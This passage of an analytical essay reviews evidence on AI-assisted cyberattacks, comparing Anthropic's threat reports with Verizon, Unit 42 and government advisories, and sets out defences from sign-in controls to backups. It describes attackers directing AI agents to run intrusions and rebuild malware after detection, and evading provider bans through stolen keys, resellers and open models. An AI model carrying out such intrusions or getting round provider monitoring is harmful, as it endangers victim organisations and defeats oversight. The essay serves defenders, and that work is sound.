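Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the study, presents the last two rows of the table as a shift from getting into systems towards working inside them. Guru and colleagues more cautiously call the shift "subtle" and say the most common techniques changed little over the year. Neither text makes clear whether the percentages are relative changes or gives the counts behind them. If they are relative, 100 occurrences of account discovery in the first half would have become about 109 in the second.

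A fall in phishing is also weak evidence of whether AI-assisted phishing works. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* from Verizon, an American telecoms company, analyses 793 accounts from Anthropic's data, covering 11 of the study's 12 months. Phishing made up 44% of the AI-assisted techniques for getting into systems. Yet in Verizon's separate collection of real breaches, the share that began with phishing has barely changed in recent years. AI may have made phishing emails easier to produce and better written without fooling many more employees.

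#### The rise in risk scores

The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose by 22.6 percentage points, a roughly 1.7-fold increase. Guru and colleagues score risk from 0 to 100, with up to 35 points for the attacker's intent, skill and similar signs, up to 35 for how much the model could help, and up to 30 for actual or possible harm. They add these parts together so that an account can score highly even when nobody has identified a victim. They say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed.

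Nearly all of the rise must have been from low to medium risk, which is less alarming than "medium risk or higher" suggests. Verizon found that less than 1% of its 793 accounts, or fewer than eight, were in the high or critical categories.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise. The scoring may have too, because an account gets more points for using a coding agent than for using a chat window. This effect was probably small, since they found little difference in overall risk between the two. They also conclude that the number of attackers using AI is growing, but they give only the share of accounts at each risk level, not the number of accounts in each half-year.

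### Whether sophistication still identifies an attacker

Anthropic argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is responsible for an attack. Investigators have often taken an elaborate campaign against many victims as a sign of a state or a large criminal organisation, but one hacktivist got into at least 14 organisations, and a group that included two undergraduates found zero-days in a security product. In an even clearer example from the August 2025 report, a ransomware seller based in Britain offered capable packages for $400 to $1,200, though the seller seemed unable to write the difficult parts without Claude.

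The study of banned accounts offers some support. Guru and colleagues found a linear correlation of only 0.28 between an attacker's technical skill and the rest of the risk score, which means skill accounts for about 8% of the variation in the other parts of the score. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic.

These figures concern whether skilled attackers pose more risk when they use AI, which is a separate question from whether an investigator can tell a spy from a criminal. Claude also graded the attackers' skill from their prompts and use of tools, and random mistakes in that grading would make the correlation look weaker than it is.

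The sophistication of an attack was an imperfect clue to the attacker before 2026 as well. GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools, although Anthropic considers it state-sponsored. Some of the people in the September cases may already have been skilled. Anthropic refers to "advanced threat actors" when it introduces the ShinyHunters case, which is in tension with the claim in its heading that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers.

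The cases support the claim that a large amount of work no longer implies a large team. Anthropic's broader claim, that intent is now the main difference between state and non-state attackers, seems too strong. Of the five groups, only GTG-20006 combined its own implants, phone malware and control of hotel networks to pursue particular officials. Access to the same model does not give a lone criminal the same resources, or the same use for what the model finds.

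Martin reports that David Agranovich, a former Russia director at the US National Security Council who now works on security at Google, says AI is giving state-grade capabilities to people who could never have built them, as the commercial spyware industry did before it. This comparison allows for differences that Anthropic's claim about intent plays down, since a spyware customer gains a powerful tool without becoming an intelligence service.

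### Familiar techniques and unknown flaws

Anthropic's statement that no operation depended on an entirely novel technique is consistent with GTG-10007 and GTG-50029 finding previously unknown flaws, because attackers can exploit a new flaw by a familiar method. That distinction does little for victims, who have no fix to install. The hacktivist used a new exploit to break into at least four websites. Those break-ins depended on the exploit, but the campaign as a whole did not, because it had other ways in.

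Verizon tested more systematically whether the techniques were new. For each AI-assisted technique in Anthropic's data, it counted how many known malicious programs and hacking tools already used it. The median was 55. Fewer than 2.5% of the observations involved a technique with one known example or none. Verizon concludes that AI mainly helps attackers automate and scale up techniques that defenders already know how to detect.

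This test could not have found a new technique, because Anthropic had already sorted the activity into ATT&CK's existing categories. As Verizon points out, "rare" here means uncommon within ATT&CK. The result also does not independently confirm Anthropic's claim, since both rest on activity that Anthropic observed and classified.

ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that links the stages of an attack and decides what to do next, which Guru and colleagues think is the most dangerous behaviour. GTG-1002 received the maximum risk score of 100 but used only 30 techniques across 13 tactics, much like dozens of medium-risk accounts. Several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques.

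Counting the stages that involve AI has the same weakness as counting techniques. How the stages connect and how often a person has to intervene probably matter more than the number of stages.

### Selected cases and missing totals

The September evidence is limited mainly because Anthropic chose the cases for being notable and gave no overall figures for misuse. A count of similar operations that failed would be especially useful. Five striking campaigns would suggest that these methods are reliable if there were ten attempts, but that most attackers get little from them if there were 500.

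The ways attackers got in may also be unrepresentative. Stolen credentials feature heavily in the September cases, but in Verizon's data, 31% of breaches began with exploited flaws and only 13% with credential abuse. Verizon acknowledges in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that its data is from 2025, before the latest frontier models. The comparison therefore can't show how AI has affected either route since.

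Agranovich raised a different concern, that some press coverage would focus on Claude's part in the attacks without mentioning that the misuse is public only because Anthropic investigated and disclosed it. Martin quotes Agranovich as saying, "If we don’t incentivize (or require) companies to share this stuff, they’ll stop."

This is a fair warning against judging AI companies by how much misuse they report, because a company that publishes nothing may have as many attackers among its users, or more. Anthropic deserves slightly less credit than this implies in the Russian case, since ReliaQuest and Microsoft had already described the hotel campaign and Microsoft had reported that the attackers used AI. But Anthropic provided the details of how the group used Claude, including to rebuild its malware.

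Agranovich's point does not explain the missing totals, which Anthropic could probably publish without exposing its investigations. It could report how many accounts it bans for cyber misuse each quarter, and how many of those had agents working inside a victim's network. A rise in these figures could mean more attackers, better detection or both. Guru and colleagues face the same difficulty with their risk scores.

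## What rebuilt malware and faster intrusions mean for defenders

Without figures for how long GTG-20006's rebuilds took, nobody outside Anthropic can work out how much the group gained from them, but a hypothetical example shows which figures matter. Suppose security companies need D hours to block each new build after its release, and the attackers need R hours to replace a blocked build. The attackers repeatedly have a usable build for D hours and then go without one for R hours, so they have a usable build for D/(D+R) of the time.

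| Hypothetical situation | D (hours) | R (hours) | Share of time with an unblocked build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer reworks the malware by hand | 24 | 240 | 9% |
| Agents rebuild it | 24 | 2 | 92% |
| Agents rebuild it, and defenders respond six times as fast | 4 | 2 | 67% |
| Agents rebuild it, but a behavioural rule survives 50 rebuilds | 24 | 100 | 19% |

The defenders do nothing differently between the first row and the second, but the attackers go from rarely having a usable build to almost always having one. This is consistent with Anthropic's claim that AI has inverted the cost of detection if R has fallen much further than D. To get back to 9% through faster signatures alone, the defenders would have to block every build within 12 minutes.

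In the last row the defenders are no faster, but they use a behavioural rule that catches most rebuilds. If the attackers need 50 two-hour attempts to find a build that evades it, R rises to 100 hours.

The example assumes that attackers learn immediately when a build stops working and only then start on the next one. It also assumes that a block reaches every customer at once and that D and R stay the same from round to round. None of these assumptions is quite realistic. Attackers who keep spare builds ready could switch almost instantly, which would bring their share close to 100%. A customer who installs updates once a week adds days to D, however fast the security company is.

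Behavioural rules may also take longer to write, because someone has to check that they don't flag innocent programs. If D were 72 hours in the last row, the share would be 42%, which is much worse than 19% but still less than half of 92%.

The share measures time, which is only loosely related to damage. A build that works for one day can copy a whole mailbox in its first hour, while an unblocked build does no harm until somebody gets it onto a victim's computer.

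### The Pyramid of Pain

The security analyst David Bianco introduced the Pyramid of Pain in a March 2013 blog post. It ranks traces by how hard they are for an attacker to change (R in the example). According to Sqrrl's *A Framework for Cyber Threat Hunting Part 1*, the methods at the top are "sticky and expensive" for attackers to change. Agents that rebuild malware reduce R at the bottom of the pyramid, so defenders have more reason to look for traces higher up.

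A research centre at MITRE developed the idea into a method called Summiting the Pyramid in 2023. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) calls for detection that is accurate as well as robust, and the two aims can conflict. A rule that flags any unfamiliar program reading saved passwords is hard for a password thief to avoid, but it will also flag an employee's new password manager.

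It is less certain than it was in 2013 that the top of the pyramid will stay hard for attackers to change. An agent can try many ways of doing the same job, and several agents can try at once. If the attackers in the example ran their 50 rebuilds in parallel, they might finish in two hours, and their share would return to 92%.

Two things probably prevent matters from getting that bad. Malware can read a file and send it somewhere in only so many ways, and easier programming doesn't add many more. Testing a new build against security products is also risky for attackers, because some products forward suspicious files to their maker, who may then see the build before any victim does.

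### Unit 42's study of 405 samples

McBroom's study for Unit 42, published on 25 August 2026, tests how AI-linked malware fares against security software in practice. Unit 42 collected 405 files from its own analysis service, the public malware repository VirusTotal and published research, then searched for them in records from computers protected by Palo Alto Networks' software. Only 12 of the files (3%) had reached one of those computers. The software raised alerts on all 12 and blocked them.

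Most of the other files had never been used against a victim. They included researchers' demonstrations, samples companies had used to test their own defences, and ordinary malware that used the name of an AI product. McBroom reasonably concludes that public collections greatly exaggerate how much AI malware attackers use.

The study's data all predate December 2025, when the activity in Anthropic's September report starts. The records from protected computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, and those from network traffic cover June 2024 to June 2025, so the newest were about 14 months old at publication. McBroom gives the dates but writes about what AI malware "currently" consists of. SecurityWeek's *AI Speeds Up Malware Development, Not Its Success Rate* omits the dates, so its readers could easily think the study describes malware from summer 2026.

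Unit 42 also defined AI malware broadly, counting any file in which AI was part of the malware, its delivery or its branding, even cryptocurrency miners with "ChatGPT" in the file name. Of the 12 files that reached protected computers, seven were versions of FunkSec, a ransomware program that several researchers think AI helped to write. Another was included because attackers had distributed it alongside AI-themed bait. The 12 files are therefore not 12 separate tests of AI-written code.

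Twelve files is a small sample in any case. Software that missed 22% of such files would still have about a 5% chance of missing none of 12 independent ones. The 12 files belonged to only five malware families, and if each family is treated as one independent test, software with a 45% miss rate would have the same chance of missing none.

Palo Alto Networks also sells the software that the study describes as successful, though this doesn't make the result false. Searching by hash could have revealed a listed file that had run without setting off an alert, and Unit 42 found none. But Unit 42 could search only for files it already knew about. It would have missed an implant that spies had built for a few officials and that nobody had uploaded or written about, even if the implant was on a customer's computer.

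The FunkSec files are the study's closest match to the Russian case. Their developer compiled seven versions in six days in January 2025, faster than the five builds in 25 days that ReversingLabs received. McBroom takes the pace as a sign of AI help. All seven versions still tried to switch off Windows' built-in antivirus software and delete its recovery copies, and Palo Alto Networks classified every one as malware. Frequent rebuilding did not help this developer much, at least against this company's software. However, there is no sign that the developer rebuilt in response to detections, as GTG-20006's agents did.

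The study therefore can't show whether GTG-20006's rebuilt implants got past their victims' defences. It is evidence against assuming that AI-written code evades behavioural detection, because the code still has to perform the actions that trigger such detection. SecurityWeek went further in its headline, claiming that AI has not improved malware's success rate. To show that, Unit 42 would have needed to compare the files with similar malware written without AI.

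### Government advice in late 2026

In June, the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk could be outdated within months (Computer Weekly, *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes*, 2026). By November, governments were describing attacks that had already happened.

Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The title of the NCSC's advice, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, sums up its view fairly well. CISA, the US government's civilian cyber security agency, followed on 30 November with an alert about attackers' agent frameworks. CISA had responded to numerous incidents at federal, state and local government bodies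 and at critical infrastructure organisations, according to its *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026). Otto (2026) reports similar alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*.

The agencies and Anthropic agree that the frameworks make attacks faster and more numerous without changing attackers' basic methods. The NCSC added that the incidents it had seen involved no new weaknesses. The agencies' evidence includes incidents they handled themselves, so it usefully supports the finding that attackers use AI across many stages. It supports the malware finding much less, because CISA's alert concerns agents that attack organisations from outside and doesn't discuss agents that rebuild implants.

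The FBI began a campaign called Countershift on the same day as CISA's alert. It runs until 1 March and involves all 55 of the bureau's field offices, according to Sanders (2026) in *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*. In the campaign, the FBI describes six changes in the threat and pairs each with a defensive action (gHale, 2026, *As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace*).

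### Defences from sign-in to recovery

Anthropic's cases suggest a priority for each stage of an intrusion:

| Stage | What attackers did in the cases | Defensive priority |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Tricked staff into approving access on a genuine sign-in page | Limits on risky sign-in methods |
| Installing an implant | Rebuilt malware after a detection | Behavioural detection |
| Staying hidden | Stopped security updates | Alerts when updates stop |
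| Keeping access | Registered devices, stole tokens and created new credentials | Rapid revocation of all of these |
| Using the victim's AI services | Ran further attacks on stolen keys | AI keys guarded like other important credentials |
| Stealing data | Took control or copied data within hours | Containment that people have approved in advance, with some of it automated |
| Disrupting recovery | Tampered with backups | Clean backups out of the intruder's reach |

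#### Sign-ins and tokens

Device code sign-in, which GTG-20006 abused for phishing, exists for equipment that cannot show a normal sign-in page, such as some meeting-room screens. Most employees never need it. Microsoft (2026) recommends blocking it wherever possible and restricting it elsewhere. Of the measures here, this may give the most protection for the effort, because it closes the group's main way in and rebuilding malware does not reopen it. Before blocking it, an organisation has to find out which of its devices depend on it.

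Microsoft also recommends passkeys, which replace passwords, and CISA recommends sign-in checks that resist phishing. Both work well against fake websites but are weaker against device code phishing, which uses a genuine website. An organisation that has introduced passkeys therefore still has a reason to block device code sign-in.

Risk-based policies offer some protection where blocking is impractical. Microsoft's system estimates the probability that a sign-in came from someone other than the account's owner, and can refuse access or require another check. Such a policy may miss an attacker who uses a stolen token, because they don't have to go through the normal sign-in.

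An intruder can return after a password reset, so the organisation also has to cancel tokens and remove any devices or credentials the intruder added. Doing this quickly takes practice, because the people who manage passwords, devices and software keys often work in different teams.

An organisation's tokens can be stolen without anyone breaking into its own network. In the 34-hour theft that Anthropic attributes to a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate, the tokens gave access to more than 40 organisations. An organisation whose tokens are stolen this way may depend on a supplier to discover the breach and warn it. Suppliers can prepare by working out how to cancel every customer's tokens at once, though all the customers' users would then have to sign in again.

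Travellers need different advice because the hotel controls the network. Microsoft suggests treating guest Wi-Fi as untrustworthy, using mobile data where practical, and never installing an update offered by a Wi-Fi sign-in page. It also advises organisations to reveal less about staff and their employers when booking rooms. That seems sensible because GTG-20006 used hotels' guest records to choose targets.

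#### Security software

Some of GTG-20006's malware stopped a computer from receiving new detection signatures. Missing updates are a warning sign that defenders can detect without recognising the malware. An alert from a central server is more reliable than one from the computer, which the attacker may control. Many laptops stop updating because they are switched off, so the most useful alert is for a computer that is online and in use but no longer receiving updates.

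CISA likewise tells defenders to watch for disabled security tools. It recommends storing logs on a separate system that intruders can't alter, which would preserve evidence even if they took over the original machine.

For behavioural detection, CISA suggests looking for sudden bursts of activity and for outgoing traffic that is unusual for a particular system. Both checks suit attacks by agents, which can try many things in a few minutes. Like Google, the NCSC considers today's frameworks noisy but warns that future ones may be stealthier. But an attacker who slows agents down to avoid notice gives up some of the speed that made them useful and leaves the defender more time.

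#### AI keys

Anthropic advises organisations to protect AI keys and the systems connected to them as carefully as they protect the credentials for their live services. A company can start by keeping keys out of public code and mobile apps. If each application has its own key, the company can cancel a stolen one without shutting down the other applications.

CISA's advice to give every account and process only the permissions it needs applies here too. In the GTG-50020 case, an AI vendor's test environment held keys that worked on live services. A test environment could instead hold a key that has a low usage limit and gives access to nothing else.

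Unusual use of an AI key can also reveal a larger breach. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole AI keys while they were inside victims' systems, so an unexplained jump in an AI bill may be the first visible sign of an intrusion. Whoever pays the bill should know to report such a jump to the security team.

#### Backups

An organisation can guard against tampering like that in the GTG-50029 case by keeping backups from several dates and storing at least one where an intruder on the live system cannot change it. It also needs to test a backup in isolation before restoring from it.

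To choose a clean copy, a team needs to know when the intruder arrived. If it wipes an infected server straight away, it may destroy the records that would have shown the date. CISA advises teams to practise preserving evidence, partly so that they can do it quickly.

If the intruder was in the network for months, the last clean backup may be too old to use. The organisation can then reinstall the software from its original source and restore only the data. Backups help much less against extortionists who threaten to publish stolen data.

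#### Containment within hours

Some of the intrusions in Anthropic's report took only hours, and responding to one can easily take that long. Suppose an attacker needs three hours to take over a company's cloud environment. An alert appears after 20 minutes, an analyst reads it an hour later, and finding a manager who can authorise shutting down the affected system takes another hour. The company then has only 40 minutes left to stop the attacker.

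Deciding beforehand who can authorise a shutdown saves most of the second hour. CISA recommends designating people to carry out containment actions that the organisation has already approved and tested. *FBI Countershift Pushes for Faster Cyber Response* (Mboizi, 2026) reports that Countershift contains similar advice about actions that may interrupt critical services.

Only one of the ten measures in CISA's alert concerns containment actions during an incident, although Eddy (2026) emphasizes containment in the headline, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*. Half are about reducing exposure beforehand, for instance by patching systems and taking them off the public internet. That balance seems right, because preventing an intrusion removes the need to contain it.

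Automating a response can save the hour before an analyst reads the alert. It works best for actions that are easy to reverse. If software wrongly suspends an employee's account, the employee loses half an hour, but wrongly disconnecting a control system could be much worse. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), Harry Thomas of the security company Frenos describes someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what they can disconnect without interrupting the water supply.

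This kind of containment can follow fixed rules and doesn't need an AI agent. NCSC's *One does not simply defend agentically* warns that defenders cannot use AI in the same way as attackers. Martin reports that David Chismon, a senior technologist at the centre, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defence is not yet mature enough to rely on. Mistakes are also more serious for defenders. A hospital's defensive agent can harm patients by shutting down the wrong system, whereas an attacker whose agent fails against nine companies can move on to a tenth.

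Small organisations may not be able to follow some of this advice. Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or a water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight. He and Thomas want the American government to help pay for shared monitoring for such organisations. Even well-staffed teams may struggle with the volume. Whitehouse (2026), in *CTO at NCSC Summary*, describes the flaws that attackers' agents find as unsophisticated and well understood, but warns that organisations without strong discipline could be overwhelmed.

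Most of the people Zurier quotes work for companies that sell security products or services. Darren Guccione, who runs Keeper Security, argues against treating AI tools as the only answer to AI attacks and recommends stricter control of privileged accounts. Keeper sells software for controlling those accounts, although CISA gives much the same advice.

### What published indicators still achieve

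If an attacker can replace a build in two hours, a hash published weeks later won't block many new infections, but defenders can still use it to find past ones. An organisation that keeps old logs can search them for the hash and find a laptop that ran the malware a month ago. Rebuilding the malware doesn't change those logs, and attackers can't easily alter them if they are stored elsewhere.

Microsoft's list of such traces from the hotel campaign contains two hashes, four domain names and six internet addresses, with the date Microsoft first saw each. Microsoft first saw both hashes in July, the month of publication, but it had seen one of the addresses in February. A company that checked only its July records could therefore have missed earlier contact with the group. The dates don't show how long the group kept using each address.

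Microsoft also published searches that look for behaviour. One finds program files that appear on a computer shortly after it joins a guest Wi-Fi network. Microsoft warns that this will also find harmless downloads, but the search doesn't depend on which build the attackers used.

Attackers can also read the published list and learn which servers to abandon. Replacing those servers used to take a person some time. GTG-20006 had AI register domains and set up servers, so this probably takes less time now too, though the group still had to obtain the new servers. Sharing indicators privately before publishing them can give defenders a head start.

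Sharing warnings quickly matters more than it used to. GTG-50020 attacked roughly thirty AI companies in about four days with similar methods. If the attacks were spread evenly, a warning at the end of the first day could have reached about 22 companies before they were attacked. A polished report two months later could not have protected any of them from that campaign.

Such a warning depends on an early victim noticing the attack and telling someone. Sanders writes that many victims contact the FBI only after an attack. Constantin (2026), in *FBI Countershift runs 90 days across all 55 field offices*, quotes the bureau's Brett Leatherman: "The sooner we hear from you, the sooner we can warn others". A description of the attackers' method would be especially useful in a case like GTG-50020's, because the method changed little from one company to the next.

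### What AI providers can and cannot stop

The arithmetic of blocked builds also applies to banned accounts, where D is the time a provider takes to notice misuse and cut it off, and R is the time the attacker takes to regain access. If the provider needs a week and the attacker can switch to another stolen key in an hour, the attacker has access more than 99% of the time. If the provider cut its response to a day, the attacker would still have access 96% of the time.

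Providers can raise R by recognising an attacker's methods on any account they use. Anthropic says it strengthened its safeguards after each cyber case, and added monitoring to catch activity related to GTG-10007 after banning the group's accounts. The best test of these measures would be how often banned groups returned and how quickly Anthropic caught them again, but it has not published those figures.

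Monitoring is most effective when an attacker relies on the model during the intrusion. If Claude agents are running the commands, cutting off the attacker's access stops them, at least until the attacker connects another model.

Monitoring can also flag legitimate security testers, because security companies attack their clients' systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. According to the NCSC, developers originally made the agent frameworks for this kind of work. A provider that blocked every request resembling an attack would take a useful tool away from defenders, while some attackers would move to a model with fewer restrictions.

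An AI provider may sometimes know about an intrusion before the victim does. Anthropic says it contacted victims, authorities and industry partners about the suspected ShinyHunters affiliates. An early warning could let a company cancel a stolen credential before anyone uses it to copy a database. If a breach lasts only three hours, though, the warning is more likely to help with the cleanup than to prevent the theft.

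Companies can also share information to fill gaps in what each of them sees. With help from Anthropic and OpenAI, Microsoft could publish advice for the people at risk from the hotel campaign.

The NCSC attributes the low cost of the recent attacks largely to freely available frameworks combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". Providers cannot control how attackers use open models. Resellers are slightly easier to deal with because their traffic still reaches the provider. But one account may mix requests from many customers, and if the provider closes it, the reseller can move all those customers to another.
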